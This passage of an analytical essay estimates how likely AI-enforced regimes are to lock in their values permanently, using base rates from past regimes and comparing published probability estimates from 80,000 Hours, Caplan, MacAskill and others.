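Several rulers have tried and failed to escape death. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a report by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, repeats some examples from MacAskill's book. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably poisonous. Kim Il Sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. These failures are very weak evidence about whether a medicine that works on the causes of ageing is possible.

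Suppose 300 regimes have tried to keep their values fixed for a thousand years, and all have failed. A standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives the next regime of the same kind a 1-in-302 chance of success, or about 0.3%. Now suppose someone would give an AI-run regime a 30% chance if the historical cases were irrelevant to it.

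| Confidence that an AI-run regime belongs with past regimes | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 27% |

With 600 failures instead of 300, none of these estimates would fall by more than 0.2 percentage points. Once the record includes a few hundred cases, the choice of reference class affects the estimates far more than the record's length does.

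One theory is that any complex organisation eventually loses its founders' values, whatever it is made of. Another is that organisations lose them because rulers die, soldiers disobey and neighbours invade. Both theories predict that every regime so far would fail, so the fact that they all did doesn't favour either one. To choose between them, we need to know why particular regimes failed and whether those causes would still exist in a world run by AI.

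Caplan gave an explanation of this kind in his 2005 text on Econlib. While free societies exist, totalitarian states must let potential successors learn from those societies or fall dangerously far behind, but successors who do so may lose faith in the system. If this is what ended Soviet communism, a world government with no free rivals would not have the same problem, and its rulers could study earlier regimes to avoid their mistakes. Hanson's examples of ageless firms and cities whose values still change suggest that such a government's values could change anyway.

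An AI-run regime would probably move from one class to the other, so it would not be reasonable to put it entirely in either. In its first years it would still depend on engineers, chip factories and perhaps human soldiers, so the historical rates are a sensible guide to that period. If it faced the failure rate of up to 6.1% a year found for modern autocracies during its first decade, its chance of surviving that decade could be as low as 53%, instead of the 90% in the escape-velocity example. Even if everything afterwards went as well as in the best version of that example, its long-run chance of survival would fall from 81% to 48%.

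### The stated probabilities

A few writers have given numerical estimates for lock-in or something close to it. 80,000 Hours divides the risk of stable totalitarianism into three steps: a totalitarian regime must emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. Using a "highly simplified calculation", it estimates the chance of all three at below 1%. For comparison, three steps with a 20% chance each would have a combined chance of 0.8%.

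| Source | Number | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI and Lock-in* | at least 20% | a society that stays stable for trillions of years is feasible, leaving aside contact with aliens |
| MacAskill for Forethought (2025) | about a third | the expected reduction this century in the variance of the future's value |
| Caplan on Econlib (2008) | 5% | a world totalitarian government emerges within a thousand years and lasts for a thousand or more |
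| 80,000 Hours | below 1% | stable totalitarianism occurs |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that such a society is possible, and offer the 20% as a lower bound that their arguments support fairly robustly.

MacAskill's figure of one third is the easiest to misread. It is the share of the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) that events this century would remove, not the probability of lock-in. Suppose the future will turn out either very good or worthless, with even odds. Events this century could remove a third of the variance by moving the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%. The reduction would be the same if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely and a two-in-three chance that it changes nothing. Only the second case looks like lock-in in the strict sense. MacAskill's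 figure also covers human extinction and AI takeover, although he attributes most of the reduction to other things. It depends partly on whether AGI arrives, and he cited forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of that at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

Caplan's 5% is unconditional, so it includes the chance that no world totalitarian government ever emerges. If one had a 25% chance of emerging, his estimate would imply a 20% chance that it would last a thousand years once established. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork.

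Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, or society stays truly unpredictable. He does not estimate their probabilities, but gives them equal odds to illustrate that this century could be extremely important if it determines which one happens. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the future is unlikely to stay unpredictable forever, though they accept that one could reasonably argue that it will probably end in extinction, evolution towards maximum reproduction, or moral convergence.

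Averaging these numbers would be a mistake, because they are estimates of different things. They also contradict one another less than they appear to. Caplan's 5% follows if permanent stability has a 50% chance of being feasible, a totalitarian ruler has a 20% chance of gaining control of the world given that it is, and such a ruler has a 50% chance of making the regime permanent. The estimates are not independent either. MacAskill bases his account of AI-enforced institutions on *AGI and Lock-in*, which cites Caplan on why totalitarian regimes fell.

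None of the numbers is a measurement either. The rate for constitutions comes from counting many cases, but there are no cases of an AI-run world government to count. The forecasters' record can't make up for this. Tarsney notes that experts' political forecasts get much closer to chance after about five years, and he knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. Caplan's accuracy over the last twenty years therefore couldn't confirm his estimate for the next two thousand.
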